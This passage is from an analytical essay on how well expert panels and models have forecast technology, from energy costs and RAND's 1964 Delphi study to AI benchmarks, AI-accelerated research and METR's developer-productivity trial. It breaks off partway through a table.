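*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is the widest check. It compares forecasts from experts and from simple models with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. Some of the models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the amount built, and others used a version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

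The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre involved in the study, reports that the models' medians were also closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. Both methods gave median forecasts that were too high for five of the six.

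Six technologies are a small sample. If experts and models were equally good, the models would still come closer on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the six results are not independent. Meng and colleagues think that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so one surprise may account for several of the errors. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead. The models may also have had a small advantage because the researchers ran them afterwards, on data up to various past years, already knowing roughly how costs had moved, while the experts made their forecasts in advance.

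The study is therefore good evidence that the experts' ranges were too narrow and that both experts and models were too pessimistic about these technologies in the 2010s. It is much weaker evidence that models are generally better than experts, and CMCC says the researchers do not draw that conclusion. Models also need a record of past costs, and organisers often turn to experts because a technology is too new to have one.

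The errors probably arose because, as Granger Morgan warned, experts are less able to predict outcomes that depend on how people and institutions behave. Auctions, subsidies and mass production helped to make wind power cheap, and engineers have no special ability to foresee them. If these forces mattered more than the experts thought, research budgets may have mattered less, although nobody has tested this by comparing the same technology with and without the funding.

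Solar power is a similar case. Most of the expert panels on solar power met before 2010, when prices began to fall quickly, and the experts expected costs to decline at about their long-term rate. In 2018 Verdolini and colleagues could not tell whether the fall was a lasting change that the experts had missed or a temporary deviation. A lasting change now looks more likely. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), a collection of published forecasts, notes recent findings that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

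In a newer approach, researchers ask experts about things they can observe and use past data to make the forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rated how complex a technology's parts are and how much builders must adapt them to each site. They then projected costs using the learning rates of earlier technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the test covered three technologies whose histories were already known, and a wide projected range overlaps with actual costs more easily than a narrow one.

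Forecasting from data also requires judgement. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. An analyst has to decide, for example, whether a factory in one country benefits from experience gained in another, and whether progress on one design carries over to others. Reasonable answers to these questions produce materially different forecasts even when the learning rate is the same.

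## Technology forecasts checked against what happened

Most energy forecasts are too recent for more than a first check, but RAND's 1964 Delphi study looked up to fifty years ahead, and most of its dates have now passed. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons. They approached about 150 people and 82 took part, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 replies per questionnaire.

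### The RAND panels of 1964

The science panel began by listing inventions that the world urgently needed and might have within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the list to 49 and asked how likely each invention was to arrive in each of several periods. They used each member's answers to work out the year by which that member gave the invention an even chance of having arrived. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

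When a panel answered a question again in a later round, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Members may have learned from one another's reasons, but the questions had sometimes also become clearer. For example, the median date for widespread use of drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while Gordon and Helmer reworded the question. They suspected that the new wording had narrowed the range but were even less sure why the date had moved.

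The panels expected that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, machines would translate languages, and organ transplants would be routine. They expected that by 2000 people would have landed on Mars, fusion would be a source of power, and regional weather control would be past the experimental stage.

How good these forecasts look depends on the scoring. In *The Delphi Method* (2016), Gordon lists 13 that were on target, including organ transplants, automatic translation and central data banks. Gordon also lists five big misses: fusion power, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, limited weather control, a Mars landing and the size of the world's population. That is a hit rate of 72%, from what Gordon calls a cursory review. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, checked 61 forecasts from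 the same RAND report and counted only 11 successes. (The percentage printed beside that count, 16.4%, would be 10 out of 61.)

The two reviews differ mainly over timing. Gordon's list covers events that happened at any date. Mullins required them to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1964 for 1984 looked 20 years ahead, so the event had to occur between 1978 and 1990.

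Even without the timing rule, the panels look overconfident about whether events would happen. Mullins's statistical analysis included 58 expert forecasts, nearly all from RAND. The panels' dates were mostly the years by which members gave the event an even chance of having happened, so about half of the events should have happened by the predicted date. By 2018, decades later, only 19 of the 58 had happened.

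Those 19 events arrived about six years earlier than predicted, on average. This average excludes the 39 events that never arrived, about which the panels were too optimistic. The panels seem to have predicted too many breakthroughs and expected some of the real ones too late.

The population panel made a different kind of error. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. It also expected 8 billion in 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020 (Bauman, 2020, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*). In the early 1960s the population was about 3.1 billion and growing by roughly 2% a year. Simply extending that rate would have given about 6.4 billion for 2000, much closer than the panel's forecast.

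Panel members agreed fairly well about when cheap contraceptives would be available, but much less about how readily people would accept them. The panel needed to get both the technology and the behaviour right to predict the population.

### Vague and selectively remembered forecasts

A reviewer often has to decide what an old forecast meant before deciding whether it came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of RAND's prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or at least millions.

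Gordon counts the forecast of general immunisation as a miss. Mullins's researchers noted that vaccines against particular diseases had existed since the early 1900s, and assumed they were misreading the forecast. They had the same trouble with a forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, because the bazooka dates from 1942. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous. They thought this was partly unavoidable, since legalistic wording would put respondents off.

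Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. RAND's even-chance dates were better than usual in this respect.

Selection bias is harder to correct. People tend to remember a forecast because it came true, as with Isaac Asimov's 1964 description of life in 2014, which newspapers praised fifty years later without scoring it systematically. Muehlhauser found that even the organisers of the best-known long-range studies never seem to have gone back to check their forecasts. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes one exception, in which researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

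Scoring a forecast before its deadline can also make it look better than it is. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) reviews 107 forecasts for 2025, 16 years early. Its scale has one grade for developments already happening and another for those "coming soon", so it measures whether a forecast seems on course. A reviewer who shares the forecaster's assumptions will probably think that it is.

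### Larger collections of forecasts

Researchers have pooled hundreds of forecasts to rely less on any single study. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that quantitative methods, such as extending trends, were more accurate than qualitative ones. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts. Experts were the most accurate at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were the most accurate for its timing.

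Mullins, who also worked on that study, later analysed 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. In this collection, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time and expert forecasts 17%. A third of the events the experts predicted occurred at some point, compared with two thirds of those predicted from quantitative trends.

This comparison is weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, while the trend forecasts came from three reports by NASA and two United Nations bodies on subjects such as spacecraft and the growth of cities. The difference in accuracy may therefore partly reflect what was being forecast, since the RAND panels listed imaginative breakthroughs and the reports covered quantities that agencies had been measuring for years.

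Mullins also concludes that every method did better than a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. But the test could only show whether a method was significantly worse than guessing. The experts succeeded 17% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance, so the result gives no reason to think they beat guessing. Muehlhauser finds the 21% figure unconvincing. The figure is based on the assumption that each event happens within 59 years, but many of RAND's events never happened, so somebody guessing dates for RAND's list would probably have scored lower.

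Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about 2020 from five sources, including a novel, written in or around the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The average score was 0.76.

Most of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 0.76 and Fye's 14% probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti treated the forecast year as a deadline, so a technology forecast for 2020 counted as a success if it arrived in 2005. They required a tested system, an experimental deployment or a product on sale, but not widespread use, and they gave partial credit. They also left out vague statements and removed caveats, so "X is possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". Removing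 caveats could lower a forecaster's score as easily as raise it. Forecasters lost no marks for failing to foresee a technology that did appear, which Kott and Perconti consider the study's most serious limitation.

Despite these differences in scoring, three studies found that forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did best. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel judge 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half of those in other fields.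 Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

### Forecasts about AI

A steady trend is less useful for forecasting when progress suddenly speeds up, as it did in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts on 38 short-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

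Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better than most participants expected. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
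| Score reached on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on reading long passages (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters on all four questions, but neither group was clearly more accurate across the whole set. Participants expected too much of some climate technologies, such as hydrogen made with clean electricity, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

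The OECD has used much smaller panels. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reports on 11 computer scientists who judged in 2021 whether AI could answer questions from the OECD's test of adult skills. They thought AI could answer about 80% of the reading questions and two thirds of the numeracy questions, and expected it to answer nearly all of both by 2026. That forecast now looks about right or a little cautious, given what models can do in harder mathematics. But the forecast started from the panel's opinion of what AI could already do in 2021.

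By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had become much better at predicting benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the forecasts of 421 people with what happened in 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and of the 73% with some experience in the field, four fifths had five years or less, so they were not a panel of senior researchers. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

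| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
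| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome about 80% of the time on average, as intended. This is much better than the panels of experts did on seed questions, although only about a third of the respondents gave usable ranges.

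The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among respondents who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the two groups gave a median almost exactly equal to the actual result.

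Forecasters were less accurate about how dangerous OpenAI would judge its models to be. They gave a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had argued, apparently correctly, that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. But a model could also be rated "high" for giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, which forecasters wrongly thought unlikely.

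In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

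Company leaders are not necessarily the best forecasters. They know about unreleased models, but they also gain from raising expectations. When progress is unusually fast, the most optimistic group also tends to score well, as it did among the wind experts. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected machines to overtake human workers by 2030 were no more accurate about the benchmarks for 2025 than people who expected it later.

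### Capability, effects and independent tests

A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores accurately can still be wrong about revenue and public concern. Benchmarks measure what a model can do under test conditions. Revenue and public concern also depend on whether companies build useful products, whether customers pay for them, and what else people are worried about.

The largest errors in Epoch AI's survey were about revenue and public concern, and they went in opposite directions. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, while public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. Todd also found that revenue grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The record therefore doesn't show that AI's effects consistently come later, or consistently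 come earlier, than experts expect.

The revenue error was not all about demand for AI. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The shortfall can be split into two factors:

actual ÷ forecast = 30.4 ÷ 16 = 1.9

outdated starting figure = 6.4 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 1.36

growth faster than forecast = (30.4 ÷ 6.4) ÷ (16 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.40

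Many of the respondents' explanations suggest that they made their forecasts by multiplying the figure in the survey's briefing. If so, about half of the error came from that figure, and the rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold in a year.

These studies contain fewer independent tests than they seem to. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect a model's general ability. The earlier formula for experts with correlated errors also applies to questions. If the forecast errors on the five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.6, they would be worth about 1.5 independent questions. Adding respondents does not add independent tests, because 130 people who give ranges for the same benchmark are all marked against one outcome.

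The Forecasting Research Institute's results show how much this matters. If its four AI outcomes were independent, a forecaster with the superforecasters' probabilities would have given all four together a chance of

9.3% × 7.2% × 20.1% × 2.3% ≈ 0.003%

or about 1 in 32,000. Such a forecaster would look hopeless. But one cause, the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, could lie behind all four. If the outcomes always came together whenever the least likely one occurred, their joint probability would be 2.3%. That is still a bad miss, but a competent forecaster will sometimes have one.

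The studies also overlap. Epoch AI and Todd both scored forecasts of FrontierMath results and of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, for some of the same months. Dozens of scored forecasts may therefore reflect only a couple of surprises, such as how quickly language models improved and how quickly businesses began to pay for them.

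## Panels asked how far AI will speed up research

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of how far AI will speed up AI research, because their deadlines are still years away. Until then, readers can judge these panels only by whom the organisers asked, how they worded the question and what reasons the experts gave.

### The 2025 pilot

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in speed and predicted how that would affect society. The main question was whether, before 2029, there would be a two-year period in which "effective compute" grew by at least as large a factor as in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

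Effective compute combines computing power and the efficiency of algorithms in one measure. Suppose a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much power to reach a given performance. Effective compute has then grown fourfold, because developers using the old algorithms would need four times the old model's computing power to match the new one.

A threefold acceleration is a bigger change than it sounds, because this growth compounds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year. If we take threefold for the algorithms, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Fitting three years of that growth into one would mean

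15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375-fold growth a year

If computing power kept growing fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve 675-fold a year instead of threefold. Both groups in the pilot thought computing power was unlikely to grow much faster. They expected any acceleration to come mainly from post-training, the later stages of training in which developers, for example, teach a model to reason.

The two years also had to end before 2029, so they had to begin before 2027. Someone who expected AI to take over research in late 2028 could reasonably have given a low probability.

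| Median probability | 8 experts | 10 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme social events | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agreed about the acceleration once they assumed that AI could outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. METR concludes that seeing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of their disagreement. They would learn much less from high scores on RE-Bench, whose research problems take about a day, because many participants already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027.

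Nearly all of the convergence came from the superforecasters. The experts' median barely moved, perhaps because they already expected AI to manage such projects or thought that something else would limit progress. Some experts could also have changed their minds without affecting the median, which would have stayed the same if the three most optimistic of the eight had each raised their answer by 15 points.

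The groups still gave very different estimates for the social events, which included world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, which did little to close the gap. If both had doubled their estimates, for example, the experts would have gone from 18% to 36% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 1%.

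Their written reasons suggest that this gap arose partly because they interpreted the question differently. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can do, and that this would transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed about whether it implied AGI. They also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes.

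More careful wording would still have left some ambiguity. Measuring effective compute exactly would mean giving a team an old set of algorithms, a far larger computer and three months to adapt, then seeing how good a model it could build. Nobody is likely to pay for that at the largest scale. METR also defined "the same performance" by how an imaginary panel would compare the models' economic value.

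### What a median of eight people can show

For the pilot, METR invited people who had done technical research in AI or had experience forecasting its progress, rather than a panel of senior researchers. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant subject, and three more had done research in machine learning. All had some experience forecasting trends in AI. METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general.

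Even eight people drawn at random from a field would give only a rough idea of what the field thinks. Each would have an even chance of being below the field's true median, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of "above" and "below". The true median lies outside the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer only if at most one person is below it or at most one is above it:

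chance of missing the true median = 2 × (1 + 8) ÷ 256 ≈ 7%

That range therefore contains the true median about 93% of the time, but it can be very wide. Suppose the eight answers were 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The median is 20%, as in the pilot, but the range runs from 5% to 60%. If the person who said 80% had not taken part, the median would have been 15%.

These answers are invented, but METR ran into the same problem. Participants' answers to several of its questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so it calls some of its combined figures fragile. It presents the results as only suggestive, and as a trial run for a larger survey.

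Readers can easily miss these warnings when others quote the numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers, repeats the 20%, 8% and 18%. It calls the study a pilot but does not mention that the groups had eight and ten members. It also omits the experts' 20.5%, so a reader would not learn that the assumption about month-long projects hardly changed the experts' median.

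### Interviews with AI researchers

For an earlier study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. The researchers had published at leading conferences or had similar experience. The questions were open-ended, and Owen grouped the answers by theme instead of averaging them.

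The researchers disagreed about how much AI would help over the next five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between. All eight thought any automation would come mainly from software engineering, such as writing and debugging code. They said this takes up much of a project's time, while choosing a hypothesis is just as important but fairly quick.

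Agents that write and run code were in wide use within two years, so the optimists look more accurate about engineering, but this does not show how much faster research goes.

The interviews also show that researchers can disagree about how useful the same AI ability would be. Owen asked what would happen if AI could replace one component of a language model with a more efficient version, then retrain and test the model. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on this kind of work, said it would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Reporting only the average of these answers would hide the fact that the two researchers do different work.

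The researchers said AI still lacked several abilities, including open-ended planning, deep reasoning and coming up with new methods. They were particularly worried about reliability, because when an agent tries an idea and reports that it failed, a researcher needs to know whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. Some also thought that agents running their own experiments might need too much computing power.

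Epoch AI has since listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale of 0 to 5. This makes it easier to see which part of the work a forecaster has in mind, although the ratings are still judgements.

### Bottlenecks

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out more formally how a shortage of one input could slow everything else down. In their model, better AI helps to find better algorithms, which produce better AI. This loop weakens if research also needs something AI cannot supply more of, such as human judgement, data or computing power for experiments.

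Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient and leaves the other unchanged, the total cost falls from 1 to

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.505

so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Any further progress on the first process is then almost worthless until somebody improves the second. Some algorithms also have a natural ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can never run more than twice as fast on that chip.

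Experiments could be the most important bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10% on the final training of its models. If researchers with AI assistants produce ten times as many ideas but have the same computers to test them on, most of the ideas will have to wait. But better researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. One attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments in AI research was inconclusive, so experts can hold very different views without contradicting any data.

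### A larger panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, is much larger. Its 339 experts answer a new set of questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, participants give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

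This design lets the organisers separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts, much as the formula for averaged probabilities in an earlier section does. In the first three surveys, disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and the experts' own uncertainty for the other 49%. The exact split depends on the assumptions Murphy and colleagues made to turn a few quantiles into full curves.

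Width grows with the square root of variance, and √0.49 = 0.7, so a typical expert's range would be only about 70% as wide as a range that also reflected the disagreement among experts. A decision-maker who consulted a single expert would probably be too confident, even if that expert was honest about their own uncertainty.

The experts' fields do not explain the disagreement. The institute compared the four groups in pairs on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. An organiser who invites two people from each field may therefore miss much of the range of opinion.

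LEAP's results also suggest how much the estimate from a panel of eight depends on who is on it. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance, while a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and a quarter gave more than 81%. If the answers were spread fairly evenly, the medians of two panels of eight drawn at random from these experts would typically differ by 15 to 20 points. The pilot's experts and superforecasters differed by 12 points on the threefold acceleration. That was a different question, but a gap that large between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

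### The survey on AI research and development

LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and development. The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* are mostly forecasts on related topics, such as coding ability and data centres, which are easier to check than the pace of research itself.

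In one survey question, experts forecast the best score that AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for 2030. The test had only 15 problems, though, so the difference between 14% and 33% was about three problems. Some forecasts were better than the median, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

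The median expert also expected the total capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow by about 17% a year, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. This is not a forecast of the computing power available for AI experiments, because the data centres are also used for other work and chips become more efficient. But it fits the pilot participants' view that hardware is unlikely to cause a sudden acceleration.

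Some participants attributed the construction of data centres and the high value of AI companies to a bubble. Others explained them by saying that AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring more people. The two explanations imply similar numbers for the next year or two but very different ones later, especially if the bubble bursts.

Opinions have also changed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they did nine months earlier. The METR pilot predates that change, so its 20% and 8% probably no longer reflect what such people think.

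### How a 23% share became a 23% chance

LEAP's first report was misleading about one of its main results. The organisers had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and completes years of research in days or weeks. According to the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. But the organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP's members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

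Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would answer 23%. So would someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects everyone to recognise it, if they give the average of the two possible results. People between these extremes have to combine several judgements:

expected share = (chance of rapid progress × share choosing "rapid" if it happens) + (chance of anything else × share choosing "rapid" anyway)

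An expert who thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance can still predict that about 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". If the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose it when rapid progress happens and 15% when it doesn't, the expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%.

Readers of the launch post pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected both the post and the report. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Some copies of the report still contain the phrase "23% chance".

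The number is the same as before, but it no longer answers the question most readers care about. No one can work out the missing probability from the answers either, because the experts did not state what they thought the panel would do in each case. Some experts may also have misread the question and given a probability.

The indirect wording did make the forecasts easier to score, because the organisers can count the votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which of three long descriptions the world resembles most. A better survey would also ask the direct question, to find out what the experts themselves believe.

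### Economists on research and growth

If AI speeds up research in general, economic growth should eventually rise too, so economists' forecasts are an indirect check on the claim. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago put two statements to a panel of 50 senior economists, most at European universities, and 39 responded. The first was that ten years of using AI would substantially increase growth in income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the following two decades. The second was that AI's effect on growth would be substantially bigger than the internet's.

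Many of the economists' comments were cautious. Nicholas Bloom, who co-wrote the study of falling research productivity described at the start, pointed out that growth has slowed since the 1950s despite many major innovations. He thought ten years was far too short for any big invention to change that. Olivier Blanchard noted that apparent breakthroughs do not always raise measured productivity. Rick van der Ploeg was more hopeful and expected AI to create new possibilities as well as replace existing work.

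Two comments show that the first statement was ambiguous. John Vickers assumed that "increase" meant compared with a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout was certain of an increase in that sense, but uncertain whether growth would be higher than in past decades. An economist's answer could therefore depend on which comparison they had in mind.

The Clark Center also weights the votes by each economist's confidence. Suppose three people agree with a statement and rate their confidence at 4 out of 10, while two disagree and rate theirs at 9. The weighted result is 12 to 18, so the minority wins. This weighting would make sense if confident people were usually right, but in the reef study described earlier, self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy.

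It is also unclear what confidence means for someone who votes "uncertain". Christian Leuz gave a low confidence score on the first statement because the size of the effect was so hard to estimate. On the second, Leuz voted "uncertain" while being "reasonably certain that the answer is we don't know". If two people both think the answer is unknowable, one may report low confidence and the other high confidence, and the high-confidence vote will count for more.

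*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents gave a direct probability for each of three scenarios similar to LEAP's, then forecast the economy under each one. This design is more informative because it separates what people think AI will be able to do from what they think it will do to the economy.

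The average economist gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet the median respondent in every group forecast economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. If the rapid scenario came true, economists expected growth of about 3.5%, similar to US growth after the Second World War. One extra percentage point a year would make the economy about 27% larger after 25 years.

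The scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, which may explain why this effect seems small for AI that can finish years of research in months or even days. Karger and colleagues had warned respondents that regulation and social norms could delay its use. Economists' reasons for expecting growth to stay close to its historical trend included slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become much better at a narrow set of tasks, such as improving algorithms, without becoming equally good at most other work. AI research could then speed up dramatically while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

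Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different effects on it, and less because they expected such AI to arrive at different times. Better tests of AI's abilities would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved. To reduce it, researchers would need to measure what happens in laboratories and companies after people start using the tools.

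## Forecasts scored by randomised trials

A randomised trial is the strongest check on a judgement about a tool's effect, because it comes closest to showing what would have happened without the tool. Comparing the tasks people choose to do with AI with their other tasks would be misleading, since they may use AI for the easy ones or the ones they dread. If a coin flip decides which tasks are done with AI, the two sets otherwise differ only by chance, so the average time without AI is roughly how long the AI tasks would have taken without it.

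Randomised trials are also good for scoring forecasts because they produce a definite result within months or a few years, and organisers can ask several panels to predict the same result before anyone knows it. The result covers only the people, tasks and tools in the trial, but it is enough to show whether the forecasters understood that case.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code is public. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

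Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and the average task took two hours.

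Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but by chance the AI tasks were also slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by using the developers' own forecasts as a measure of difficulty:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. Because the equation uses logarithms, the proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives the 19% slowdown. METR puts the 95% confidence interval at 2% to 39%. The trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it is strong evidence against the large savings that everyone had predicted.

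| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
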